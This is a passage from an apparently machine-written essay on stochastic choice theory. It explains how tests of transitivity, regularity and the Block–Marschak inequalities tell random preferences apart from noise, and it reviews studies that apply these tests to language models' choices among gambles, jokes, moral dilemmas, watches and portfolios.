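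McGranaghan and her co-authors make a similar point with a looser criterion, which requires only that people choose their preferred lottery at least half the time. Most published designs are compatible with expected utility by that criterion. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that it is too loose. When they simulated choices by someone who clearly violates expected utility, the looser criterion detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 runs, while the strong test detected it in 9,727.

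Their reply is convincing about statistical power, but a more powerful test doesn't remove the problem of pooling. The human data are of limited use either way for deciding between noise and random preference. A choice probability that shifts but stays above one half fits both noise around expected utility and an urn containing some preferences that violate independence. If a single chooser's probability crosses one half, that rules out expected utility under both accounts.

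### Draws that violate expected utility

The mixture test is more robust than the scaling test when drawn preferences depart from expected utility. For example, a weighted-utility chooser might assign utilities of 0, 0.55 and 1 to nothing, €50 and €120, and give €50 half the weight of the other two outcomes. For this chooser, A is worth 0.55, M 0.52 and B 0.50, so M falls between A and B, as betweenness requires. But C is worth 0.06 and D 0.10, so the chooser prefers A to B but D to C.

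An urn containing this preference and others like it would fail the scaling test but meet every mixture prediction. If P(C,D) falls and P(A,M) doesn't, betweenness preferences drawn from an urn are a better explanation than independent noise with a common distribution. If both fall, noise is a natural explanation, but so is an urn of rank-dependent preferences.

### Noise that keeps the probabilities equal

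Some Fechner models also pass the scaling test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that such models can satisfy P(A,B) = P(C,D), provided the noise isn't added to expected utility itself. One example adds logit noise to the logarithm of expected utility. If getting nothing has zero utility, scaling both lotteries down leaves the ratio of their expected utilities unchanged, so when P(A,B) is 0.88, P(C,D) is also 0.88. The mixture test still detects the noise, since P(A,M) is 0.64 and P(M,B) is 0.81, both below 0.88.

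A harder case is noise that shrinks as options become more alike. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study the formula

P(a,b) = F([u(a) − u(b)] / d(a,b)),

where d measures how different the two options are. A given gap in value then counts for more between similar options, which are easier to compare. They illustrate this with an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, who tuned a risky and a safe lottery until each participant was about equally likely to choose either. A third lottery that dominated the safe one beat it 95 per cent of the time, but beat the risky one only 78 per cent of the time. In a Fechner model those two figures should be equal.

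Let u be expected utility and d the straight-line distance between the lists of probabilities that define two lotteries. M is halfway between A and B, and scaling down shrinks every difference to a fifth, so

[u(A) − u(M)] / d(A,M) = ½[u(A) − u(B)] / ½d(A,B) = [u(A) − u(B)] / d(A,B)

[u(C) − u(D)] / d(C,D) = 0.2[u(A) − u(B)] / 0.2d(A,B) = [u(A) − u(B)] / d(A,B).

All the pair probabilities stay at 0.88, as under random expected utility. The distance was chosen to produce this result, and other distances wouldn't. In the nested logit model, for example, all pairs within a group of similar options are the same distance apart.

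The match is expected if an urn's utilities for the three prizes follow a joint normal distribution. The expected utilities of lotteries are then also normal and correlated, and He and Natenzon show that probit models with correlated noise fit their formula, with d as the standard deviation of the difference in utility. This random-expected-utility model is therefore itself a moderate utility model, so an experimenter couldn't tell the two apart from choices between pairs.

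The menu of all three lotteries can still help. Random expected utility predicts that the chooser never takes M, whereas He and Natenzon's formula covers only pairs and so makes no prediction. Both noise and random preference imply regularity, which means that adding M can't raise the share of A or B, so the relevant evidence is how often the chooser takes M.

### Choosers who want to randomise

Ryan describes Mark Machina's 1985 proposal that a person may strictly prefer a particular mixture of two lotteries to either lottery alone, and so randomise on purpose. Economists often cite Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 experiment, in which participants answered the same questions repeatedly, as evidence that people do this.

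Suppose someone's ideal is to play A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise, and let M be a lottery that gives A or B with equal probability. If offered A or B, they choose A 70 per cent of the time. If offered A or M, they choose A only 40 per cent of the time, because M gives A half the time and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If offered M or B, they always choose M, because ever choosing B would lower the chance of A further below 0.7.

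M is therefore chosen over A 60 per cent of the time and over B every time. Neither random expected utility nor additive noise around expected utility can produce this pattern; with additive noise, M would have to be worth more than both A and B. Smaller preferences for mixing are harder to detect. With an ideal of 0.88, P(A,M) is 0.76, close to the logit figure of 0.73. P(M,B) is again 1, so an experimenter would need both comparisons to distinguish this case from logit.

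### Testing language models

A researcher can ask one language model the same questions many times, which avoids pooling answers from different people. *Sparks of Rationality* tested language models on the independence axiom, among other requirements, and scored them by the share of their decisions that complied. It found that models that reason before answering scored higher.

Such a score can't separate the accounts by itself. If a researcher compares one answer about A and B with one about C and D, the random-expected-utility chooser is consistent 79 per cent of the time and the logit chooser 58 per cent. A model could therefore fail about a fifth of these tests while following expected utility on every draw. The direction of the failures is more informative. The logit chooser chooses A and D in 35 per cent of cases and B and C in only 7 per cent, while the random-expected-utility chooser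 chooses each of these pairs 10.5 per cent of the time.

The same study found that the small model Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned, switched almost deterministically from a certain amount to a gamble near the point where their expected values were equal. Most lottery pairs would reveal little about such a model, because choice probabilities near 0 or 1 may hardly change even when the gap shrinks to a fifth. Useful pairs would have to be close to the switching point.

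*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) assumes additive noise when measuring how closely choices follow expected utility. It fits a softmax over expected utilities to choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in insurance-claims triage and in bets on urns. The measure is the fitted sensitivity, which is the inverse of the noise scale τ. Its interpretation depends on whether the choices come from additive noise or random preferences. If a model drew its expected-utility preferences at random, its choice probabilities for C and D would match those for A and B, but the fitted sensitivity would be five times as high for C and D. A researcher might conclude that the model decides more carefully when the chances are small, although its preferences and consistency hadn't changed.

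## Can cycles in choice frequencies tell the accounts apart?

Tests based on dominance or mixtures need lotteries, or at least options whose parts a researcher can vary. A transitivity test needs only three options and enough repeated choices between each pair, so it works equally well for jokes, moral dilemmas and cities. If a chooser usually takes a over b and b over c, how often must it take a over c?

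### Three grades of transitivity, and a different limit

Stochastic transitivity has three standard forms, each of which sets a minimum for P(a,c) when P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half. The strong form requires P(a,c) to be at least the larger of the two, the moderate form at least the smaller, and the weak form at least one half.

The random-preference account sets a different limit, which the 90, 90 and 60 per cent chooser in Si's example broke. Any draw that ranks c above a must also rank b above a or c above b, so the chance of the first can't exceed the combined chances of the other two. Rearranged, this is the triangle inequality:

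P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1

| Condition | Lowest P(a,c) when the others are 0.7 and 0.6 | Lowest P(a,c) when both others are 0.9 | Share of all possible probabilities that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Triangle inequality | 0.3 | 0.8 | 67% |

The last column treats every combination of three probabilities as equally likely. Chawla and colleagues test the strong grade on language models, while most of the human debate concerns the weak grade and the triangle inequality. The middle columns show that neither the weak grade nor the triangle inequality implies the other, though with three options the moderate grade implies both.

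With up to five options, pairwise choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple can always be produced by some probability distribution over preference orderings. Moderate stochastic transitivity implies the triangle inequality, so it also guarantees such a distribution for up to five options. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger sets. He and Natenzon give an example with six options that satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity but can't be produced by any distribution over orderings.

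### Why identical noise implies the strong grade

In the additive-noise model, P(a,b) = F(v(a) − v(b)). The noise terms share one distribution, assumed continuous here, so F is the same for every pair. The difference between two noise terms is also as likely to be positive as negative, so F(0) is one half. F rises immediately on either side of zero, because two draws from the same distribution always have some chance of landing arbitrarily close together. So P(a,b) is at least one half exactly when v(a) is at least v(b).

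The rest generalizes the argument from the snack-food example. If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half, then v(a) ≥ v(b) ≥ v(c), so the gap from a to c is at least as large as each of the other two. F never falls as the gap grows, so P(a,c) is at least as large as both P(a,b) and P(b,c).

A constant tremble doesn't change this, because it leaves the order of the probabilities intact and moves none of them across one half.

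One reliable violation of strong stochastic transitivity is therefore enough to reject independent, identically distributed noise, without estimating any values or assuming a particular noise distribution. Satisfying the condition is much weaker evidence for such noise, because a random preference model can satisfy it too.

### A cycle made of coherent orderings

An urn can break even the weak grade. Suppose it holds three orderings, each with weight one third.

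| Ordering | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | yes | yes | yes |
| bca | no | yes | no |
| cab | yes | no | no |
| Choice probability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The chooser takes a over b two times in three, b over c two times in three, and c over a two times in three. These majorities form a cycle, though every draw is a consistent ranking. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with draws in place of voters. The triangle inequality still holds, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the most the inequality allows. If the three majorities in a cycle are equal, an urn can't produce majorities above two-thirds, so a cycle of three 70 per cent majorities would rule out every urn as well as identical noise.

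*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an everyday example of the paradox. An adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days. For each meeting, a student offers her two of three places on campus, and she always picks the nearer one. Distance gives her a complete ranking every time, but over many meetings her choices form a two-thirds cycle like the one above, and the student suspects her of being irrational. Another adviser, whose figures are 90, 90 and 70 per cent, looks more sensible and meets the weak grade, but those figures break the triangle inequality, so no set of locations could explain the choices.

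### What the human data show

The best-known evidence for intransitive choice comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance of winning and taking 25 cents off the prize. Someone might choose the bigger prize when the chances differed by only 1/24, but the better chance when they differed by 4/24, which would produce a cycle. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern, and gave them each pair 20 times with other questions in between. He concluded that some of them violated weak stochastic transitivity and that their preferences were intransitive.

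Both steps of this argument are doubtful. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with more suitable statistics and found that only one of the violations was significant. The voting paradox shows that someone with coherent preferences can break the weak grade. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequality instead. Six of the eight participants had choice frequencies outside its limits, but chance could easily explain this for all but one of them.

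Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 unscreened students, three sets of five gambles, and 20 repetitions of each pair. Of the 54 resulting sets of frequencies, 18 fell outside the limits, but only two did so significantly, both from the same student. To check that the test could detect violations, they simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of choice probabilities that no urn could produce. The test rejected the urn 77 per cent of the time.

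This is good evidence that people's choices between such gambles are compatible with an urn of orderings, but it doesn't favor an urn over additive noise, which also satisfies the triangle inequality. Telling the two apart would require a test of the strong grade.

The same data show why counting cycles is a poor test. For each student and set of gambles, Regenwetter and colleagues counted the cycles among 200 triples of single choices. The highest count was 55, in data that didn't significantly violate the triangle inequality, while one of the two data sets that did had only 29. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, or about 50 in 200, even though choice probabilities of one half satisfy every condition in the first table. A language model whose single answers sometimes contradict each other may likewise just be close to indifferent.

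### Birnbaum's objection

A more basic problem is that the frequencies for separate pairs don't show which choices were made together on any one occasion. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) shows this with two imaginary people who each answer all three questions in 100 blocks.

| Choices within a block | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with abc | 33 | 0 |
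| Consistent with cab | 33 | 0 |
| Consistent with bca | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a | 0 | 66 |
| Reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| P(a,b), P(b,c), P(a,c) | 0.66, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.66, 0.34 |

The first person is coherent in every block and the second in none, but their choice frequencies are almost the same and both satisfy the triangle inequality. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at which choices occur together.

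Birnbaum also doubts that people draw a new ordering for every choice. In his preferred model, a person keeps one set of preferences throughout a block of questions and makes independent errors, at a rate that can differ from pair to pair. He supports this with data from 327 people who answered the same ten questions twice. On one question, 256 gave the same answer both times, compared with about 181 expected if the two answers had been independent. Much of that gap must come from differences between people, as Birnbaum acknowledges, since anyone with a settled taste will repeat an answer.

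His evidence from within individuals is more informative. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in repetitions close together than in repetitions far apart. Their preferences seem to have drifted during the session. This is evidence against models in which people draw a new preference at random for each choice, and equally against models with fixed values and independent noise.

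Birnbaum and his opponents agree that there is little sign of real intransitivity. He thinks most people in these experiments had a single transitive ordering and made some errors, and he cites an estimate that only 1 per cent were truly intransitive in one condition. But one student chose in a cycle through four of the gambles in 12 of 20 repetitions, while any urn with independent draws would produce a given cycle of four at most 32 per cent of the time. Birnbaum isn't sure this result is real, because there were several sets of four to search for a cycle.

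Drift is less of a worry when we question a language model in fresh conversations. But then no two answers come from the same conversation, so we couldn't distinguish a model that behaved like the second person from one that behaved like the first.

### Ten versions of Llama

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave gambles from the human experiments to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, open-weight models from Meta. Half were base models, which only continue a text, and half were chat or instruct versions, which Meta trained further to answer users. The study used five sets of five gambles, with the odds and prizes written in six formats. Each model saw each pair of gambles in a set in both orders, with ten random seeds, and answered with a single token. This gave 20 answers per model for each pair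 in each format, and 60,000 in all.

Song and colleagues compared two hypotheses, weak transitivity and an urn of orderings, with an unrestricted alternative for every combination of model, gamble set and format. Of the 600 comparisons, ten gave substantial evidence against the urn and one against weak transitivity. All 11 involved chat or instruct versions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six used the format that wrote odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, so wording may matter.

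The urn was also the better of the two hypotheses in most cases. Song and colleagues measured support with Bayes factors, which favour the more restrictive hypothesis when both fit the data equally well, so the urn's lead is not in itself support for random preference. With five options, about 5 per cent of all possible combinations of choice probabilities fit an urn, and about 12 per cent satisfy weak transitivity. If every combination starts out equally likely, data in perfect agreement with both hypotheses can therefore give the urn a Bayes factor of about 20, and weak transitivity only about 8.

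If a model chose at random, its choices would strongly favour the urn in this comparison. Probabilities of one half lie well inside the urn's limits but on the boundary of the weak grade, where small sampling errors create cycles of majorities. A model that always picked the first gamble would produce the same result, because pooling the two orders gives ten choices each way. If the base models answered in either of these ways, that could explain why they consistently favoured the urn and never violated it, since a violation requires choice probabilities well away from one half.

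Independent, identically distributed noise would also pass both tests, so the results don't favour either account. The ten violations of the urn, if real, count against both accounts.

### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues did test the strong grade. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. They gave the models every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly.

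To measure intransitivity, Chawla and colleagues first rank the items by Borda count, which is an item's average rate of winning against all the others. For each triple i, j, k in descending order of Borda count, the deficit is

max{0, max[P(i,j), P(j,k)] − P(i,k)}.

This is how far the choice between the outer two items falls short of what the strong grade requires. The overall measure is the average over all triples. If the strong grade holds exactly, every deficit is zero, but the measure can miss some violations. In the snack-food example, the choices break the strong grade. However, Fruit Snacks have a higher Borda count than M&M's despite losing to them, and with the snacks in that order the deficit is zero. With 50 items, though, each ranking depends on many more comparisons.

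Even a transitive chooser would show some deficit in a limited sample. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that gives the probability of choosing one item over another as a non-decreasing function of the difference in their Borda counts. They simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve, with the same number of answers for each pair, and check how often the simulated deficit is as large as the real one. They reject the single-ranking hypothesis for nearly every combination of model and task.

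Pooling answers to different prompts could have caused this. If a model had one set of fixed values under one wording and a different set under another, the pooled answers would look like draws from an urn. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. In all eight, the deficit was significantly larger than in the simulations. The table gives the median excess over the simulated average, in percentage points, for three of the tasks.

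| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.15 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.40 | 7.76 | 1.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.13 | 3.29 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.75 | 8.64 | 2.41 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.77 | 9.24 | 6.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.79 | 3.93 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.72 | 8.59 | 0.02 |

An excess of 8 or 9 points is large, because these are averages over all triples, including those that comply. The excess for Qwen 3.6 on city populations is statistically significant but negligible.

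One weakness is that the simulations assume choice probabilities depend on the gap in Borda counts, whereas under additive noise they depend on the gap in values. The two gaps are only roughly equivalent. Two cities that both beat nearly every other city have almost the same Borda count, even if one of them always beats the other. Running the test on simulated answers from an ordinary logit model would show whether the difference matters.

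The other weakness is in how the items were labelled. Each item appeared under a random letter, so that a model's bias towards certain letters would not favour certain items. But the published algorithm draws the two letters once for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. A bias towards one letter would then shift the probability for that pair in every trial, and repetition would not average it out. Suppose a, b and c have fixed values of 1, 0.5 and 0 in logit units, so that P(a,b) is 62 per cent and P(a,c) is 73 per cent. If the letters help a by half a unit against b and hurt it by half a unit against c, the two probabilities swap, and the choices violate the strong grade even though the values never changed. Buchanan and Foster found strong label preferences in several models when the two options were identical, so this is a real possibility. Chawla and colleagues mention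 that one could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

### Does a breach of the strong grade rule out fixed values?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences with independent, identically distributed noise can explain their data. This follows from the proof above if we set aside the two weaknesses. But they also write that all random utility models satisfy the strong grade, "including Thurstone and Bradley–Terry" (the second is the logit model for pairs). That is true only under their definition, which requires identical noise. Under the broader definition, the urn in the voting paradox is also a random utility model, and it violates even the weak grade.

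The claim also fails for some models with fixed values. Thurstone's general theory lets some items fluctuate more than others. If the noise is normal and independent, with a separate standard deviation σ for each item, then

P(a,b) = Φ((v(a) − v(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

A chooser might value a, b and c at 1, 0 and −0.1, with noise whose standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 10. It almost always takes a over b, because the gap between their values is ten times the standard deviation of either item's noise. The noise in c is so large that comparisons with it are close to coin tosses, so P(b,c) is 0.504 and P(a,c) is 0.544. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be nearly 1. The chooser falls short by 46 percentage points, even though its values are fixed, its noise is independent across items and it has only one ranking of the values.

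A language model's noise could easily vary between items, since the model may know the populations of some cities much better than others. When DeepSeek-R1 compared city populations, 13.8 per cent of the triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, against an average of 5.7 per cent. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to several conflicting rankings and fit a mixture of them. But unusually large noise for Denver would also produce more violations in the triples that include it.

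Human judgements break the strong grade even when there is a correct answer. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo in which prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time against the one with a different shape, and they split evenly between the two equal rectangles. The difficulty of comparing some shapes explains this more naturally than the idea that the inmates held several competing views about area.

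All these cases still satisfy the moderate grade, and normal noise always does, whatever the variances and correlations. Henry Halff published the key argument in 1976. Normal noise fits He and Natenzon's formula, with d(a,b) as the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. The noise difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c, and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. If v(a) ≥ v(b) ≥ v(c), it follows that

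[v(a) − v(c)] / d(a,c) ≥ ([v(a) − v(b)] + [v(b) − v(c)]) / [d(a,b) + d(b,c)].

The right-hand side lies between the ratios for the two shorter comparisons, so P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c).

A reliable breach of the moderate grade would therefore be much more informative than a breach of the strong one. It would rule out fixed values with any kind of normal noise, but an urn could explain it if the triangle inequality still held. The noise must be assumed normal because independent noise around equal values can produce a cycle if its shape differs from item to item. For example, three dice could have 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third, with each number on two faces. All three average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

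Chawla and colleagues don't report how often their models break the moderate grade. The MST column in their tables contains a "multiplicative cycle residual", not a measure of moderate stochastic transitivity. They give one example of a full cycle. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If this holds up, normal noise around fixed values can't explain it. But it is one triple out of 19,600, and some triples will form cycles by chance when the choices are close. An urn could explain the cycle only if the three majorities add up to no more than 200 per cent. The same limit applies to the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit, because each of its components is a logit model and so equivalent to an urn. The choice frequencies they have already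 collected are enough to count the triples that break the moderate grade, and how many of those also break the triangle inequality.

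## What do menus of three or more options add?

Tests of transitivity use only pairs. Larger menus let a researcher see how adding a third option affects the choice between two others, as with the menu of two lotteries and their mixture. Random preference and random utility models both imply regularity, so a violation is evidence against both. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only logit implies the stricter condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

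### Regularity and independence

Regularity means that adding an option to a menu never raises the chance of choosing an option already there. Every urn obeys it, because any ordering that ranks a first among a, b and c also ranks a above b, so adding c can't create new draws that choose a. Additive-noise models obey it too, since on a finite list each is equivalent to some urn. Adding trembles preserves regularity, because picking uniformly at random from the menu gives the same choice probabilities as drawing every ordering with equal probability.

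Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the fixed-odds requirement of Luce's Choice Axiom, which *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) writes in this form:

P(a,b) / P(b,a) = P(a; M) / P(b; M)

Here P(a; M) is the chance of choosing a from a larger menu M. Under logit, both sides equal exp((v(a) − v(b))/τ), which does not depend on the other options.

Urns often break this condition. In the invented urn of three portfolios, the chooser takes B over A by 7 to 3 when only those two are available. Adding the guaranteed portfolio C makes the shares 70 per cent for B, 10 for A and 20 for C, so the odds of B against A rise to 7 to 1. The most cautious preference in the urn ranks C first, A second and B third, so C takes its whole share from A, and regularity still holds throughout.

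### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to independence concerns duplicate options. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) credits it to Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book, though the usual example now involves buses. In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire considers a traveller choosing between a car and a bus with equal travel times. A logit model gives each a probability of one half. If the researcher lists red buses and blue buses as separate options, the model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the car loses share even though the buses differ only in colour.

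Any other independent, identically distributed noise gives the same answer, since three options with equal values are then interchangeable. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) attributes the error to the independence assumption. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning makes the blue one attractive too, so their noise terms should be correlated.

An urn can represent this directly:

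| Ordering | Weight |
|---|---|
| car, red bus, blue bus | 0.25 |
| car, blue bus, red bus | 0.25 |
| red bus, blue bus, car | 0.25 |
| blue bus, red bus, car | 0.25 |

The traveller takes the car half the time, whether one bus runs or both. When both run, the traveller takes each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the car against the red bus therefore rise from even to 2 to 1, which violates independence but not regularity.

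If adding a duplicate bus leaves the car's share at one half, the noise terms cannot be independent and identically distributed. A fall to one third rules out only urns that always rank the two buses next to each other, because an urn with all six orderings equally likely would produce the same fall. Noise terms that are correlated between the buses would also limit the fall in the car's share, as in the nested logit model. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) studies the general pattern, called the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more from options like itself than from others.

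### The Block–Marschak inequalities

Regularity is part of a larger set of conditions that characterise urns completely. The table shows the calculation of these conditions for option a in the earlier logit model, where a, b and c have weights of 4, 2 and 1.

| Quantity | Value | Orderings it measures |
|---|---|---|
| P(a; abc) | 0.571 | abc, acb |
| P(a,b) − P(a; abc) | 0.667 − 0.571 = 0.095 | cab |
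| P(a,c) − P(a; abc) | 0.800 − 0.571 = 0.229 | bac |
| 1 − P(a,b) − P(a,c) + P(a; abc) | 0.105 | bca, cba |

The difference in the second line, for example, is the probability of the ordering cab, because if a beats b but isn't chosen from the larger menu, c must have beaten a. Each of the four quantities is the probability of certain orderings, so it can't be negative. These four constraints are the Block–Marschak inequalities for a, and b and c have four each as well.

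*Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) notes that, with three options, choice probabilities fit an urn exactly when they satisfy regularity on every menu. The middle two lines are regularity conditions, and the last line is the sum of two regularity gaps, one for b and one for c.

Suppose a chooser splits evenly between a and b. A researcher then adds a decoy, c, which is worse than a in every respect but not worse than b in every respect, and a's share rises to 60 per cent. The ordering cab would need a probability of 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, which is impossible. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this kind of shift in people in 1982, and it is now called the attraction effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) uses the name for the stronger case in which the decoy reverses which option the chooser favours. As *Associative Networks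 in Decision Making* (2026) points out, regularity excludes any such rise in an option's share. Neither noise around fixed values, even correlated noise, nor a fixed urn can explain the rise, so the values or the urn must change with the menu.

With four options, regularity is no longer enough. Suppose a wins 50 per cent of choices against b, 30 per cent when c joins, 30 per cent when d joins instead, and 5 per cent when both join. Each share falls as the menu grows, so these figures satisfy regularity. But c displaces a in 20 per cent of draws and d does so in 20 per cent, so together they can displace it in at most 40 per cent. At least 10 per cent should remain. The corresponding inequality catches this:

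P(a; ab) − P(a; abc) − P(a; abd) + P(a; abcd) = 0.50 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.05 = −0.05

*Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the general formula. For an option x in a menu D, it sums P(x; E) over every menu E that contains D, with a plus sign if E has an even number of extra options and a minus sign if the number is odd. If the choices come from an urn, the sum is the probability that x ranks below everything outside D and above every other option in D.

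Block and Marschak proved that every urn satisfies these inequalities. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in *A representation theorem for finite random scale systems* (1978). If a researcher knows the choice probabilities on every possible menu and they satisfy all the inequalities, some distribution over orderings reproduces them exactly. According to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), a manageable set of conditions for pairwise choices alone is out of reach because a related problem is NP-hard.

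Falmagne's theorem applies only when there is choice data for every menu. In 1990, Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that also works for incomplete data, but *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) notes that this condition generally involves infinitely many inequalities.

### Eighteen watches

In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) applied this standard to two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The options were 18 Apple Watches, described by features such as model, size, colour and price. They told each model that it was buying a watch for itself and had to reply with the number of one option.

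Eighteen options have about 6.4 quadrillion orderings and 262,125 menus of two or more. Chang and colleagues used all the pairs and triples and 3 per cent of the menus of each larger size, 8,807 menus in all. They asked each model about each menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order. Their algorithm then searched for the closest set of choice probabilities that some urn could produce. It treated the probabilities for the missing menus as unknowns and could set them to whatever values best satisfied the Block–Marschak inequalities.

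| Model | p-value | Distance from nearest urn | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.000 | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.000 | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 |

Neither model's choices fit any urn, so they don't fit additive noise either. If spread evenly over the menus, GPT-6 Luna's distance would amount to moving about 10 percentage points from one watch to another in every menu, and DeepSeek's about 5. Sampling error can't account for distances this large, since with 2,000 answers per menu it would typically produce at most about 2 points.

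This is the most direct evidence against both accounts, at least in their exact form, but it could be due to the order in which the watches were listed. Chang and colleagues shuffled the watches, which reduces order effects but doesn't remove them. A model might always take the first of two watches listed but pick its favourite from a list of three. With random orders, the favourite would get half the choices from a pair and all of them from a triple, which breaks regularity even though the model has one favourite throughout. An attraction effect would also break regularity, and the overall distance can't distinguish the two. Comparing the misfit for separate list positions and menu sizes would help tell them apart.

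### Adding a worse portfolio

Buchanan and Foster tested a special case with simpler predictions. They offered language models two portfolios, a and b, and then the same two plus a third, c, with a lower expected return and higher risk than either.

Under logit, the odds between a and b stay fixed whatever c is. They also stay fixed under an urn in which every draw respects this kind of dominance, because c is never first, so a and b each win from the larger menu in exactly the draws in which they win from the pair. Both accounts therefore require independence here, although they usually differ on it.

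Buchanan and Foster use the index 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log odds between a and b when c is added to the menu. The index equals 1 if the odds don't change. Gemma 4 has the lowest average, 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B has the highest, 0.920. If the log odds changed by the same amount in every comparison, these averages would correspond to changes of 2.73 and 0.16. A change of 2.73 would turn an even split between a and b into 94 to 6, and a change of 0.16 would turn it into 54 to 46.

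Because D is measured in logits, decisive models score worse on the index even when their choice probabilities barely change. A change of 2.73 can lower the probability of choosing an option from 99.9 to 98.5 per cent, which hardly matters. One way to correct for this is to divide each model's change by κ, the number of logits per point of value in its fitted formula, where a point is roughly one percentage point of expected return. The table gives the corrected changes for the open-weight models, along with their scores for treating identical portfolios equally, where 1 is perfect.

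| Model | Menu index | Implied change in log odds | Same change in points of value | Score on identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.5 | 0.797 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 0.269 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.088 |
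| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 | 0.836 |

By this rough measure, Gemma 4 goes from the worst model to the best. But none of the changes is negligible, and these scores have no sampling error because they come from recorded logits. When Buchanan and Foster reworded the prompt, Gemma 4's index rose only to 0.260 or 0.281.

The commercial models' scores run from 0.301 for GPT-4o to 0.802 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but they are harder to interpret because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the OpenAI and Anthropic models' odds from sampled answers, with 50 queries for each three-option menu. If a chooser's true split were always 70 to 30, estimating it from 50 answers with c on the menu and 50 without it would give an average index of about 0.83, even though adding c did not change the odds. The sampling error would be much larger if the chooser almost always picked the same option.

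Trembles also allow the odds between two options to change somewhat under the random-preference account. When a chooser trembles, it picks the worse of two options half the time and the worst of three a third of the time. If it otherwise always takes a, the odds of a against b can rise by half when c joins, which gives an index of 0.80. Scores far below 0.80 are hard to reconcile with draws that respect dominance, with or without trembles.

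### Position bias

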